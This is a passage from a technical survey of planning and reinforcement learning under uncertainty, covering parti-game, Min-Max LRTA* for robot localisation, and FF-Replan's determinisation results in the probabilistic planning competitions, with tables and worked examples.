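Parti-game needed far fewer steps than the other methods, but Moore and Atkeson warn against drawing general conclusions. The other methods searched for the shortest path on their grid, while parti-game searched for any path. The other methods can also handle chance and arbitrary rewards. But Moore and Atkeson gave them the coarsest grid that still left a path open, while parti-game had to find suitable cells by itself. Parti-game's steps were a quarter as long, so Moore and Atkeson divided its total of 3,816 by four. They also note that A*, a standard search algorithm, needs only 857 updates on the same grid if the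 robot's movements aren't counted.

Another comparison shows how much parti-game gains from cells of different sizes. Moore and Atkeson ran a version that divides every cell in the space whenever the robot is in a losing cell:

| Task | Dimensions | Steps, parti-game | Cells, parti-game | Steps, equal cells | Cells, equal cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point in the maze | 2 | 3,816 | 119 | 4,205 | 1,024 |
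| Puck on a hill | 2 | 1,493 | 14 | 9,895 | 256 |
| Rod among obstacles | 3 | 3,164 | 149 | 8,594 | 8,192 |
| Puck on a hilly surface | 4 | 3,632 | 20 | 9,337 | 256 |
| Nine-joint arm | 9 | 3,142 | 85 | out of memory | out of memory |

In the maze, the version with equal cells took only ten percent more steps, so uneven cells explain little of parti-game's lead over the other learning methods there. The savings in memory and computation are much larger. For the rod, parti-game made about 130,000 updates and the version with equal cells made 13.1 million.

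The nine-joint arm has to curl up, rotate and uncurl to reach a position on the other side of a barrier, without touching the barrier or itself. Parti-game found a path of 52 steps after exploring for about sixty times as many steps. A grid with two divisions per joint already has 2^9 = 512 cells, but it was still too coarse for the arm to get through. Moore and Atkeson also tried arms with fewer joints and found that the number of cells did not grow exponentially with the number of joints. They thought many real tasks might be like this, but had no further evidence.

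In the puck-on-a-hill problem, the puck's engine is too weak to push it straight up to the goal, so it first has to move away and build up speed. The state consists of the puck's position and velocity. After 200 attempts from random starting points, parti-game had placed its small cells along the line between states in which the puck is fast enough to get over the steep part and states in which it is too slow. The algorithm had no prior information about this line. Large cells were good enough elsewhere.

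### Searching for a gap that isn't there

In the *PartiGame Algorithm* section of a 1996 survey of reinforcement learning, Kaelbling praises how parti-game organises exploration. After a failure, the robot tries something very different, and it makes small local changes only when it has exhausted these alternatives.

It doesn't always do so. In *Robust, Efficient, Globally-Optimized Reinforcement Learning with the Parti-Game Algorithm* (1998), Al-Ansari and Williams tested it in a maze with a single barrier between the start and the goal. Parti-game created 1,194 cells and took 553,340 steps, most of them in search of a hole in the part of the barrier closest to the goal, which would have made the route very short. After each division, the new cells had no records, so the planner again assumed that the robot could get through. The robot went around the barrier only once the cells were so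 small that passing through them would have taken more moves than the detour.

Al-Ansari and Williams changed the algorithm so that it divides only the largest losing cells along the border and leaves the non-losing ones whole. The robot also aims for the middle of the boundary between two cells rather than the centre of the next cell. In the same maze, this version needed only 21 cells and 1,469 steps. It took fewer steps than the original in five of six tasks and never created more cells. But its final paths were sometimes longer. The arm's took 112 steps, compared with 58 for the original.

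Parti-game's adversary determines when the map is too coarse, but not which of the many possible gaps to look for first. This result suggests that search order can make a difference of a factor of several hundred.

Neither version is certain to find the shortest route. Parti-game stops dividing cells once it has a route that works, so it can miss a shortcut. In one maze, it found only the longer of two routes. Al-Ansari and Williams therefore added a step that continues after the robot has found a path. It divides cells along borders where the values on the two sides differ by more than one, since a hole there would be a shortcut. The added step found the better route after eight more rounds and 22 more cells. The algorithm has no natural stopping point, because it has no way to check whether a shorter route still exists.

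### Reusing earlier searches

In Likhachev and Koenig's tests, parti-game solved its game almost 30,000 times on average before the robot reached the goal. Most of the calculations were nearly identical, because a new outcome usually affects only a few cells.

Their algorithm, *Minimax LPA\**, reuses the earlier results. For each cell, it stores the value from the previous search and a new value computed from the current values of the neighbouring cells using the worst-case equation. If the two are equal, the cell needs no work for now. When the robot observes a new outcome, the algorithm updates that cell and follows the change outwards only as far as it affects the robot's next decision. It also uses estimates of the distance to the robot to avoid cells irrelevant to the robot's route. The search has to start afresh after parti-game divides cells, because the map has changed too much.

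Likhachev and Koenig compared four implementations on 25 two-dimensional terrains in which obstacles covered 30 percent of the area. An implementation that solved every game from scratch without distance estimates took 39 minutes and 51 seconds on average, while Minimax LPA\* took 1 minute and 45 seconds. A version that only reused earlier results took 1 minute and 54 seconds, so reuse provided most of the gain. The robot moved the same way with all four implementations, so Minimax LPA\* reduces computation but not exploration. They had not yet compared it with other fast implementations under the same conditions, and did not test it in higher dimensions.

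### Coarse cells or real chance

*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists three conditions for using parti-game: the same action in the same state always has the same result, the robot knows where the goal is, and it has a local controller. Moore and Atkeson considered the last two fairly easy to relax. A robot can learn a simple controller from local experience. If it doesn't know where the goal is, it has to search the whole space on a grid as fine as the goal region, but so would any other learner.

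Random outcomes are harder for parti-game to handle. If the same move from the same cell leads to different places, the algorithm treats the cell as too large and divides it. But if the robot's wheels slip at random, smaller cells don't make the outcome more predictable. Moore and Atkeson concede that, in principle, any amount of noise could make the algorithm divide the whole space into ever smaller cells if it ran for long enough. In some trials they had added quite substantial noise without seeing the algorithm get stuck. As a possible remedy, they suggest statistical tests of whether the position within a cell explains the different outcomes.

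An engineer can also reduce the adversary's choices without dividing cells. *Dionysos.jl (2024)*, which describes a software platform for designing control systems, recommends controllers that adjust to the exact position within a cell. The adversary has no choice of outcome if every starting position in the cell then leads to the same next cell.

In program synthesis, the opponent is part of the problem as well as a way of testing the map, because a tool has to construct a controller that works whatever its environment does. *The Second Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2015) (2016)* describes a method that solves such a game on a coarse model of the system. Like parti-game, the method looks for improvements along a border, here the one between states from which the controller is sure to win and states whose status is still unknown. It splits a state there into a part from which the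 controller can force a win and a part from which it may not be able to.

*Performance-Driven Environment Abstraction with Multi-Timescale Learning* (Guan, Maity and Tsiotras, 2026) adapts the size of cells without an adversary, in problems that involve chance. The method estimates how good each action is on average, both for a cell and for the smaller cells it could be divided into. It divides the cell if these estimates differ enough, and it merges cells that don't need to be separate, which parti-game never does. In one of the paper's grid worlds, no single action works from every position in a large cell beside an obstacle, so the agent has to choose its action at random and may stall there until the method divides the cell.

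## A robot that does not know where it is: Min-Max LRTA*

A robot that uses parti-game always knows exactly where it is but has no map. Koenig and Simmons also studied the opposite problem, in which a robot has a perfect map of a maze but doesn't know where in the maze it is. *Real-Time Search in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Koenig and Simmons, 1995) introduced *Min-Max LRTA\**, an algorithm for problems of this type. It extends *Learning Real-Time A\** (LRTA\*), which Richard Korf published in 1990 for worlds without uncertainty. *Solving Robot Navigation Problems with Initial Pose Uncertainty Using Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Koenig and Simmons, 1998) applied a more general version to the lost robot.

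### Sets of possible positions

The robot's *pose* is the square it is on and the direction it faces. It can move forward one square, turn left or turn right, and each counts as one action. Its sensors detect whether there is a wall directly in front of it, behind it, to its left and to its right. Koenig and Simmons assume that movements and sensors never fail, which they consider a good approximation in mazes. The robot must reach a goal pose and know it is there before it stops.

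If the robot knew its starting pose, it would only need to find the shortest path. Because it doesn't, it can at best keep a list of the poses that fit everything it has seen. In one example, it sees walls on every side except in front, which fits seven poses in the maze. It then moves forward. The map shows what the robot would see next from each of the seven poses, but the views differ, so the robot can't predict which one it will get. After looking, it can cross off the poses that don't match.

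Koenig and Simmons call the set of remaining poses a *belief* and treat each belief as a state. The robot always knows its current belief, but an action can lead to several new ones, depending on what the robot sees. The planning problem is therefore nondeterministic, although nothing in the maze is random. "Nature" chooses what the robot sees, and here it represents the robot's ignorance of its starting pose.

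This makes a hostile nature a less far-fetched assumption than it was for the unreliable gripper. A plan's worst case is what happens from the least convenient possible starting pose, and it doesn't require a long run of bad luck. An opponent that always gives the least helpful observation consistent with the earlier ones has in effect only delayed choosing the starting pose.

The *minimax goal distance* d(s) is the smallest number of actions that is sure to take the robot from belief s to a goal, whatever it sees on the way:

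```
d(s)  =  0                              if s is a goal
d(s)  =  1 + min_a  max_s′  d(s′)       otherwise
```

Parti-game uses the same equation for its cells. A belief is a goal if all its poses are goal poses, so the robot doesn't always have to find out where it is. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) shows a maze in which the best plan is to move forward twice. The robot is then certain to be in one of two goal poses, but it can't tell which.

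Planning is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs, each of which is a set of poses the robot might have. A maze with 6,500 poses has 2^6,500 such sets. Most of them can never come up, but Illah Nourbakhsh had already shown that a complete minimax search can still be infeasible for such tasks.

### Searching a little, then moving

Min-Max LRTA\* avoids the complete search by alternating between planning and moving. A complete plan has to cover every observation the robot might make, but if the robot moves and then looks, it only has to plan for what it saw.

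The robot keeps an estimate h(s) of the minimax goal distance of each belief. At the beginning, all estimates can be zero. It then repeats these steps:

1. If the current belief is a goal, stop.
2. Choose some beliefs around the current one to search. Koenig and Simmons call them the *local search space*.
3. Raise the estimate of each of these beliefs to 1 + min_a max_s′ h(s′), unless it is already at least that high.
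4. Take the action whose worst outcome has the lowest estimate.
5. Observe the result, update the belief and start again.

The size of the local search space determines how much the robot plans before each move. The robot looks only one action ahead if the space contains just its current belief, and does a complete minimax search if the space contains every belief that is not a goal. Koenig expects a short look-ahead to suit agents that act about as fast as they plan, such as simulated ones, and a longer one to suit real robots, which move slowly.

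With a longer look-ahead, the estimates in the local search space depend on each other. The algorithm updates them in order, starting with the belief whose new estimate is lowest, so it updates each one only once. It also stores each belief only once, however many routes lead to it. A game tree of the kind chess programs use would contain a separate copy for each route and could grow exponentially with the look-ahead.

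### Three runs in a corridor

A corridor of five squares is enough to see the algorithm at work. We give the robot a compass, so that it only has to move left or right, and let it see whether there is a wall at either side:

```
| 1   2 (goal)   3   4   5 |
```

The robot sees no wall, so its belief is {2,3,4}. It might already be at the goal, but it can't tell. Suppose it is actually on square 4, looks one action ahead, starts with all estimates at zero and breaks ties by going right.

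On the first run, both directions have an estimate of 0, so the robot raises the estimate for {2,3,4} to 1 and goes right. It sees the wall on its right, so it knows it is on square 5. It then walks back to square 2, for a total of four actions.

We then put the robot back on square 4 without telling it that it started there before. It keeps its estimates. Going right could lead to square 5, which now has an estimate of 1, so the robot goes left. It sees no wall, so its belief is {2,3}. Both directions again have an estimate of 0, and it goes right, back to square 4. Its belief is now {3,4}, both directions have an estimate of 1, and it goes right again, to square 5. It then has to walk back again, and the run takes six actions.

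On the third run, the robot goes left twice. If it had started on square 3, it would now see the wall on its left. It sees none, so it must be on square 2, and it stops.

| Belief | True distance | After run 1 | After run 2 | After run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {4} | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {5} | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| {2,3} | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {3,4} | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
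| {2,3,4} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Actions in the run | | 4 | 6 | 2 |

From now on the estimates stay the same, and the robot takes two actions every time it starts on square 4. The second run was worse than the first, and Koenig notes that such setbacks are common while the robot is learning.

The estimates only rise, as in Heger's Q̂-learning, and Koenig describes Min-Max LRTA\* as a generalisation of Heger's method. Unlike Heger's learner, this robot can determine all the possible outcomes from its map.

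### How many actions it can take

The algorithm makes no assumption about how nature behaves. A plan that reaches the goal against the most hostile nature also reaches it against any other, so the robot needs no probabilities for its starting poses.

Koenig and Simmons give an upper limit on the number of actions in a run. It applies if no initial estimate h₀ is above the true distance:

```
number of actions   ≤   h₀(start)  +  Σ_s [ d(s) − h₀(s) ]
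```

The proof keeps track of how much the estimates have risen. After the robot updates the estimate of its current belief, that estimate is at least 1 higher than the next belief's. Each action therefore either takes the robot to a belief with a lower estimate than the current one had before the update, or raises the current belief's estimate. No estimate can rise above the true distance, so the estimates must eventually stop rising. The second run in the corridor started from an estimate of 1 and raised the estimates by 5 in total, which accounts for its six actions.

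In the corridor, the true distances add up to 15, so a robot that starts with estimates of zero needs at most 15 actions. It can start with better estimates by taking, for each belief, the largest distance from any pose in the belief to the goal. This is easy to compute because it ignores the uncertainty. The estimate for {2,3,4} is then 2, the limit falls from 15 to 5, and the robot goes left twice on its first run from square 4.

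Koenig shows that in a problem with n states where the goal can always be reached, the robot needs at most n(n−1)/2 actions if its initial estimates are zero and at most n−1 if they are perfect. He also shows that a robot with a look-ahead of one can need that many. In one problem with five states, it takes ten actions even though the goal is one action away from the start.

The limit is usually far higher than the number of moves the algorithm needs. Min-Max LRTA\* behaves like LRTA\* if every action has only one outcome, so Koenig could test it on the eight puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a square frame. With the best of four sets of initial estimates, it took 327 moves on average, while the limit averaged 1.24 million. More accurate estimates didn't always help. One set was at least as accurate as another in every state, yet the algorithm needed 2,236 moves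 with it and only 1,410 with the less accurate one. Koenig attributes this to the algorithm following the differences between neighbouring estimates, which therefore matter more than how close each estimate is to the true value.

### Better than the worst-case optimum

No method that acts before it has a complete plan can guarantee a good first run, so Koenig and Simmons emphasize performance on repeated tasks. If no estimate changes during a run, every action leads to a belief whose estimate is at least 1 lower, so the run takes at most d(start) actions. A longer run must therefore raise at least one estimate. Since estimates can rise only a limited number of times, the number of runs that take longer than the worst-case optimum is also limited.

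But nobody can predict when those runs will happen. The robot in the corridor has never been in the belief {1}, so its estimate there is still zero instead of 1. If it always starts on square 4, it will never correct that estimate. If it starts on square 3, it walks over the goal without recognising it, sees the wall at square 1 and turns back. That takes three actions, which is within the worst-case optimum, but in a larger maze a new starting pose could lead to another long run.

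The same gap in its knowledge means the robot can do better than the worst-case optimum, taking two actions from square 4 instead of three. A complete minimax plan would also take two actions from there, but in other mazes the robot can even beat such a plan. A minimax planner rejects an action if one of its possible outcomes is bad enough. The robot also plans for the worst case, but it learns only from the outcomes that actually occur, which may be much better. Its estimate for an outcome that never occurs stays low, so it may go on using an action that the planner would reject.

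### Holes in the floor

The limit on the number of actions is infinite if any belief has an infinite minimax goal distance. Koenig and Simmons therefore guarantee success only in *safely explorable* domains, where this distance is finite from every state the robot could enter before reaching a goal. Their mazes qualify if the robot can reach every pose from every other and the maze is not so symmetrical that two poses always look alike. The robot can then find out where it is and go to the goal, whatever it has done before.

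A finite minimax goal distance at the start doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach the goal. If square 5 in the corridor is a hole from which the robot can't climb out, the minimax goal distance of {2,3,4} is still 3, because the robot can go left. A complete minimax search would find this plan. But on its first run with a look-ahead of one, the robot has no reason to prefer left, goes right and falls into the hole. Koenig mentions robots that fall down staircases and actions that "blow up the world".

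He suggests a longer look-ahead as a remedy. If the robot in the corridor included square 5 in its search, it would find that no action leads out of that square. How far it has to look depends on the domain, because the path into a trap may be long. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* (2019) describes a later relative of LRTA\* that examines a fixed number of states before it commits to a series of actions. The agent fails if it runs out of states to examine without finding a goal.

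Some harmless problems, such as stacking two blocks with the unreliable gripper, aren't safely explorable either. Koenig's version of the algorithm leaves out any action that might not change the state, since a worst-case plan never needs one. This rule would remove the only useful action in the stacking problem, though a planner that assumes fairness would accept it.

### What probabilities would add

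Andrew Barto, Steven Bradtke and Satinder Singh had also extended LRTA\*, with *trial-based real-time dynamic programming*. This method also alternates between planning and acting, but it averages over the possible outcomes instead of assuming the worst, so it requires their probabilities. Koenig and Simmons argue that it doesn't apply to their task because the robot has no reliable probabilities for its starting pose.

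A designer could make up probabilities, for example by treating all poses as equally likely. This would do little harm if the robot really started in many different places. But a robot that always starts on square 4 of the corridor gets the same observations on every run, even if the planner treats them as a new random draw each time. The averaging planner for the six-cell maze made a similar mistake about the robot stuck against the barrier.

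However, if the robot nearly always started at its charging station, planning for the worst possible starting pose would usually waste time. Koenig accepts that one wouldn't necessarily use minimax search given reliable assumptions about nature.

He also applied Min-Max LRTA\* to a problem in which nature is an actual opponent. A hunter chases a prey around a ring of six places, and they take turns to move one place. They can move in either direction, except that between places 1 and 6 they can move only from 1 to 6. The hunter starts at 3 and the prey at 1.

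An earlier method by Toru Ishida and Richard Korf makes the hunter follow the prey along the shortest path. It works if the hunter is faster, but at equal speeds the prey can run in circles forever. The minimax plan catches the prey in at most four moves. The hunter goes to 2, and the prey has to walk into it or escape to 6. The hunter then returns to 3 while the prey, which can't go back to 1, moves to 5. When the hunter moves to 4, the prey again has to walk into it or retreat to 6. Finally the hunter moves to 5, the only place the prey can go.

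### Five hundred mazes

Koenig and Simmons tested the lost robot in simulation on 500 random mazes of 49 × 49 squares, each with more than 6,500 poses. At the start the robot saw openings on all four sides, a view that matched more than 1,100 poses on average. It repeated the same task from the same starting pose, without knowing that the pose was the same, until its behaviour stopped changing.

They gave the robot two tasks. In the *navigation* task it had to reach a goal square, and its initial estimates were the distances to the goal from the farthest possible pose. In the *localisation* task it only had to find out where it was, and its initial estimates were zero because better ones are hard to find. They also compared a look-ahead of one with a longer look-ahead, in which the robot searches until it finds a plan that is certain to reach a goal or rule out at least one pose.

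| | Navigation, one step | Navigation, longer | Localisation, one step | Localisation, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, first run | 113.32 | 50.48 | 13.33 | 12.24 |
| Actions after learning | 49.15 | 49.13 | 8.82 | 8.81 |
| Runs until behaviour settled | 16.49 | 3.14 | 102.90 | 21.55 |
| States searched, first run | 113.32 | 73.46 | 13.33 | 26.62 |
| Estimates stored after learning | 446.13 | 85.80 | 1,782.26 | 506.63 |

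In the navigation task, the robot with the longer look-ahead did almost as well on its first run as after learning. It searched more states before some moves but fewer in total, because it made far fewer wasted moves. With a look-ahead of one, the robot needed more than twice as many actions at first and took about 16 runs to catch up. In the localisation task, the longer look-ahead saved only about one action on the first run and doubled the searching.

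Finding the worst-case optimum would have required a complete minimax search, but the results still limit how far the robot can have been from it. After learning, the robot takes no more actions than the worst-case optimum. The optimum was therefore at least 49.15 actions on average in the navigation task, and the first run with a look-ahead of one took at most 2.31 times the optimum. With the longer look-ahead, the first run was within 3 percent of the optimum. The robot also stored far fewer estimates than there are possible beliefs, since it only needs to store those that differ from their initial values.

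Michael Genesereth and Illah Nourbakhsh had earlier used a similar search for a plan that is certain to rule out a pose, but their robot kept nothing from one run to the next. Koenig and Simmons show a maze in which both methods begin by moving forward, because this rules out a pose soonest, though it would be better to turn round and go to the end of the corridor. Min-Max LRTA\* eventually learns to turn round, while the earlier method makes the same mistake every time. Koenig and Simmons did not run the earlier method in the 500 mazes. Learning made little difference to navigation with the longer look-ahead, but in localisation it cut the number of actions by more than a quarter.

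Koenig (2001) adds in *Minimax Real-Time Heuristic Search* that the robot can stop a task and resume it from somewhere else, because its estimates don't depend on where it started. All these results assume perfect movement and sensing. If a wheel slips or a sensor misses a wall, the robot may rule out its true pose, and planning for the worst case among the remaining poses won't correct that error.

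## A competition winner that assumed the best outcome: FF-Replan

Min-Max LRTA\* alternates between short searches and moves, and each search plans for the worst observation. FF-Replan also alternates between planning and acting, but it assumes favorable outcomes. In June 2004 it won the first international competition for probabilistic planners, although it ignored the probabilities that most other entries reasoned with.

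The version of FF-Replan that won the competition assumed that every action would have its most likely outcome. A later version instead assumed the most helpful outcome, which is max-max planning, and did even better on the same problems.

*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes the rules. Ten planners from seven groups faced twenty problems they had not seen. A server sent the planner a state, the planner replied with an action, and the server drew the outcome at random and sent the next state. Each planner had fifteen minutes per problem to run thirty trials.

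### Every outcome becomes an action

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) gave the first technical description of the planner. The planner first *determinises* the problem by replacing each uncertain action with actions that each have only one result. The later version makes one new action for every possible outcome. For example, the unreliable gripper's move becomes two actions, "put the block on the tower" and "drop the block on the table", and the planner can pick either.

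FF, a fast planner for problems without uncertainty, then finds a plan for this easier problem. FF-Replan carries out the real actions that correspond to the plan's steps. If an action's result differs from the one in the plan, FF-Replan calls FF again from the new state, and it repeats this until it reaches the goal.

If FF always found the cheapest plan, this would be max-max planning exactly. The best-case equation takes the best action and then the best outcome of that action. Choosing the two one after the other is the same as choosing the best pair:

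```
max_a  max_s′  [ r(s,a,s′) + V(s′) ]   =   max_(a,s′)  [ r(s,a,s′) + V(s′) ]
```

Each pair (a,s′) is one of the new actions, so V(s) is the value of the best route to the goal in the determinised problem. In practice, FF looks for a short plan but does not guarantee the shortest.

Replanning doesn't make the planner less optimistic. A max-max policy specifies an action for every state, including those the agent reaches through bad luck. FF-Replan computes the same policy, but only for the states it visits. After the gripper drops a block, the new plan again begins with a move that is assumed to work, so a planner that minimises minutes never chooses to paint.

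### Keeping only the likeliest outcome

The version that won in 2004 replaced each uncertain action with a single one that always had the most probable outcome. With the same gripper, this leads to the opposite choice. The most likely result of a move onto the tower is a drop, so in the determinised problem the move never works, and the planner paints. If there were no paint, it would find no plan, even though an agent that kept trying would soon succeed.

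So this planner is optimistic only where success is the most likely outcome. It ignores a 40 percent chance of disaster or of success when another outcome is more likely. Yoon and colleagues point out that any rule that keeps only one outcome can leave out an important one, and that it is easy to design a problem on which such a rule does badly.

The all-outcomes version can't miss a possible route to the goal, but its other theoretical guarantees are weak. It takes an action only if some possible sequence of outcomes then leads to the goal, however unlikely that sequence is.

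### The results of 2004

Fourteen of the twenty problems came from two noisy versions of classical planning domains. In Blocksworld, a block slipped onto the table a quarter of the time. In Boxworld, a truck delivering boxes ended up in the wrong city a fifth of the time. A planner could recover from either mishap. The version of FF-Replan that assumed the most likely outcome reached the goal in 360 of 420 trials on these problems, while the runner-up, mGPT, which used the probabilities, reached it in 150. The all-outcomes version, tested later, succeeded in all 420.

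The planners that used probabilities had trouble with large problems. The number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of blocks, and the largest problem had 21 blocks. FF could find a plan without considering most of the arrangements.

The results were different on the other six problems. The table shows how many times each planner reached the goal in thirty trials. The last column gives the average for the best possible plan, calculated from the success probabilities that Younes and colleagues report.

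| Problem | All outcomes | Likeliest outcome | mGPT | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploding Blocksworld | 5 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| Fileworld | 29 | 14 | 30 | 30 |
| Tireworld, no rescue | 7 | 7 | 16 | 17 |
| Tireworld, paid rescue | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 11 | 0 | not attempted | 19 |
| Zeno Travel | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

In Zeno Travel, boarding a plane succeeds one time in twenty and otherwise has no effect. The version that used only the most likely outcome therefore treated boarding as impossible. The all-outcomes version planned as if boarding would work the first time and tried again when it didn't.

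Towers of Hanoise is the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with disks that the player can drop and lose forever. Moving two disks at once is quicker but riskier at first. The best plan moves single disks until the biggest one is in place and then moves pairs, and it succeeds 62 percent of the time. A planner that always moves pairs to save steps succeeds 37 percent of the time. That is about 11 times in 30, which matches how often the all-outcomes version succeeded. The other version's score of zero is harder to explain, since a planner that always moved single disks would succeed 39 percent of the time.

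Fileworld, in which an agent must sort thirty files into folders, was partly a test of speed. The likeliest-outcome version needed about a minute for each successful trial, so it had time for only about fifteen.

A planner could also reach the goal every time with a bad plan. In the second Tireworld problem, a driver with a flat tyre could call for help, at a penalty equal to the reward for arriving. FF-Replan arrived every time, but its score was not positive. Driving straight to the goal and calling for help at every flat gives an average reward of −29, while the best strategy, which sometimes gives up, averages almost 45.

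The organisers also ranked the planners on these six problems alone. FF-Replan finished near the bottom, although a fault in the server distorted the winner's score on Tireworld. Younes and colleagues concluded that FF-Replan won overall mainly because a disproportionate number of the problems were noisy classical ones. They had designed some of the others to defeat replanners, but too few to change the result.

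### Winning again in 2006

FF-Replan did not enter the second competition, in 2006, but Yoon and colleagues ran it on the problems afterwards. The table shows the percentage of successful trials, with the official winner, FPG, for comparison.

| Domain | Dead ends | All outcomes | Likeliest outcome | FPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | no | 86 | 77 | 63 |
| Elevators | no | 93 | 93 | 76 |
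| Random | no | 100 | 73 | 65 |
| Zeno World | no | 100 | 7 | 27 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | yes | 52 | 52 | 43 |
| Drive | yes | 71 | 0 | 56 |
| Pitchcatch | yes | 54 | 0 | 23 |
| Schedule | yes | 51 | 0 | 54 |
| Tireworld | yes | 82 | 69 | 75 |

On average across the nine domains, the all-outcomes version succeeded in 77 percent of trials, FPG in 54 percent and the most-likely-outcome version in 41 percent. Five of the domains had *dead ends*, which are states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. The all-outcomes version still beat every official entrant in three of those five.

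Yoon and colleagues looked into this and found that many of the problems were easier than they seemed. In Exploding Blocksworld, explosions were much less of a concern than in 2004. Many Tireworld problems didn't require a careful choice of route, and in some that did, FF-Replan apparently got no flat tyres by luck. They suggested that future organisers use a replanner to check that their problems were hard enough.

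Optimism also made some of FF-Replan's plans longer. On Blocksworld, a planner called FOALP solved every problem in an average of 37 actions, while the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan took 73 on the trials it completed. One likely reason is that it sometimes planned for an action to fail. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, picking it up and putting it down. But a failed pickup also leaves the block on the table, so the determinised problem contains a one-step shortcut. Yoon and colleagues think such shortcuts helped FF find plans faster, but an agent that follows one has to plan again if the pickup succeeds.

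### What makes a problem interesting

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked which problems require a planner to use probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a summary of their work, gives three conditions. There must be more than one route to the goal. The agent's choices must affect which route it takes, since otherwise only luck matters. There must also be a dead end that the agent can avoid, but not trivially, meaning that at some point two actions could both still lead to the goal but one is more likely to end in the dead end.

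The 2004 Blocksworld does not meet the third condition, because the planner can always pick up a dropped block again. Success there is therefore weak evidence of how well a planner handles risk.

In their simplest interesting problem, someone is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. People below will certainly put the ladder back if the person calls out. Climbing down without it is quicker but has a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. Both versions of FF-Replan choose to climb down, because a safe descent is both the most likely outcome and the best one, and calling for help takes an extra step.

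Little and Thiébaux also considered a third way to determinise a problem, which keeps all the outcomes but gives each a cost of −ln p, where p is its probability. The sum of these costs along a plan is −ln of the product of the probabilities, so the plan with the lowest total cost is the one whose exact sequence of outcomes is most likely. The safe descent now has a cost of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the climber calls for help.

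The Tireworld problem from the competition shows why this isn't enough. Each move between towns causes a flat tyre with probability 0.15, and a car without a spare is then stuck. The direct road takes nine moves and has no spares. A longer road takes 17 moves but passes four places with spares. The car can carry one spare at a time.

```
direct road:    0.85⁹                                =  0.23

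longer road:    first 3 moves, no spare yet:   0.85³                      =  0.61
                each stretch of 4 moves with a spare (at most one flat):
                               0.85⁴ + 4 · 0.85³ · 0.15                  =  0.89
                last 2 moves with a spare:                                   1

                0.61 · 0.89³ · 1                     =  0.43
```

The figure for the longer road is a lower bound. For instance, a tyre that goes flat just as the car reaches a spare does no harm, and the car can skip one of the detours if it still has an unused spare. Younes and colleagues account for such cases and get a success probability of just over 0.57, about two and a half times that of the direct road.

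FF-Replan takes the direct road because its determinised problem lets the planner choose whether a tyre goes flat, so picking up a spare only adds steps. It succeeded in seven of thirty trials, which matches the calculated 23 percent. The method based on −ln p also takes the direct road, because the most likely single execution there has a probability of 0.23, while the most likely one on the longer road, 17 moves without a flat, has a probability of only 0.06. A spare is valuable because it makes many *other* executions succeed too, and a planner that judges a plan by one execution can't take this into account, however well it chooses the execution.

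These conditions concern only the chance of reaching the goal. A problem without dead ends can still be expensive for an optimistic planner, as in the Tireworld problem with paid rescue. The criticism did change the tests. Geisser and colleagues (2019) report that later competitions shifted to probabilistically interesting problems in response to the dominance of determinising planners.

### Averaging over sampled futures

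Yoon and colleagues wanted to keep FF's speed without letting the planner choose the outcomes of its actions. One of their proposals was *hindsight optimisation*, which Givan had already used with two other researchers to control congestion in networks. Before planning, the planner randomly draws the outcome each action would have if taken at each future time step. Once these outcomes are fixed, nothing is uncertain, and a planner like FF can find the best plan for this one future. The planner repeats this for many futures and combines the results.

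Yoon and colleagues suggested combining the plans by recording the first action of each and taking the most common one. On the roof, climbing down is safe in 60 percent of the futures, and in those it is the shortest plan. Climbing therefore wins the vote by 60 to 40, even though it carries a 40 percent chance of a fatal fall. If the planner instead calculates how often the goal can still be reached after each first action, it gets 60 percent for climbing and 100 percent for calling, so it correctly chooses calling.

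Even then, the planner remains somewhat optimistic, because it knows each future when it makes its plan and the agent won't. Write R for the total reward of a plan in a given future. Then

```
max_plan E[ R ]    ≤    E[ max_plan R ]    ≤    max_future max_plan R

(best real plan)        (hindsight)             (max-max)
```

The first inequality holds because choosing a plan separately for each future can't be worse than choosing one for all of them. The second holds because an average can't exceed the largest value.

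Suppose that, instead of calling for help, the climber can use a rope that holds with probability 0.7 or go to the back of the roof, where there are two drainpipes. Each pipe holds with probability 0.5, independently of the other. At least one pipe holds in 75 percent of the sampled futures, and the planner uses one that holds because it plans with each future's outcomes already given. It therefore rates the back of the roof at 0.75 and chooses it over the rope. But the climber can't test the pipes, so the real chance of success there is 0.5. A max-max planner would rate both options as certain to succeed.

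Yoon and colleagues (2008) report in *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* that, despite this bias, their planner did better than FF-Replan and several probabilistic planners on many problems. They also give conditions under which the method is sure to be effective, and examples where it goes wrong. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, since the planner has to solve a new set of planning problems for each state it encounters.

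A simpler remedy is *policy rollout*. The planner simulates each available action several times, drawing outcomes at random and using FF-Replan to choose all the later actions. It then takes the action with the best average result. A prototype clearly improved on FF-Replan in the Exploding Blocksworld problems of 2006. Policy rollout would also work on the roof, because the danger is only one step away. It would probably help less in Tireworld, where the first spare is three moves away and FF-Replan, which takes over after the first move, chooses routes without regard to spares.

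### Unknown facts and coin flips

Optimism has worked much better in robot navigation. A robot crossing unfamiliar ground often plans with the *freespace assumption*, treating every place it hasn't seen as passable. It takes the shortest route its map doesn't rule out, adds any obstacles it sees to the map, and plans again when one blocks the way. This looks just like FF-Replan, and parti-game treats untried moves the same way.

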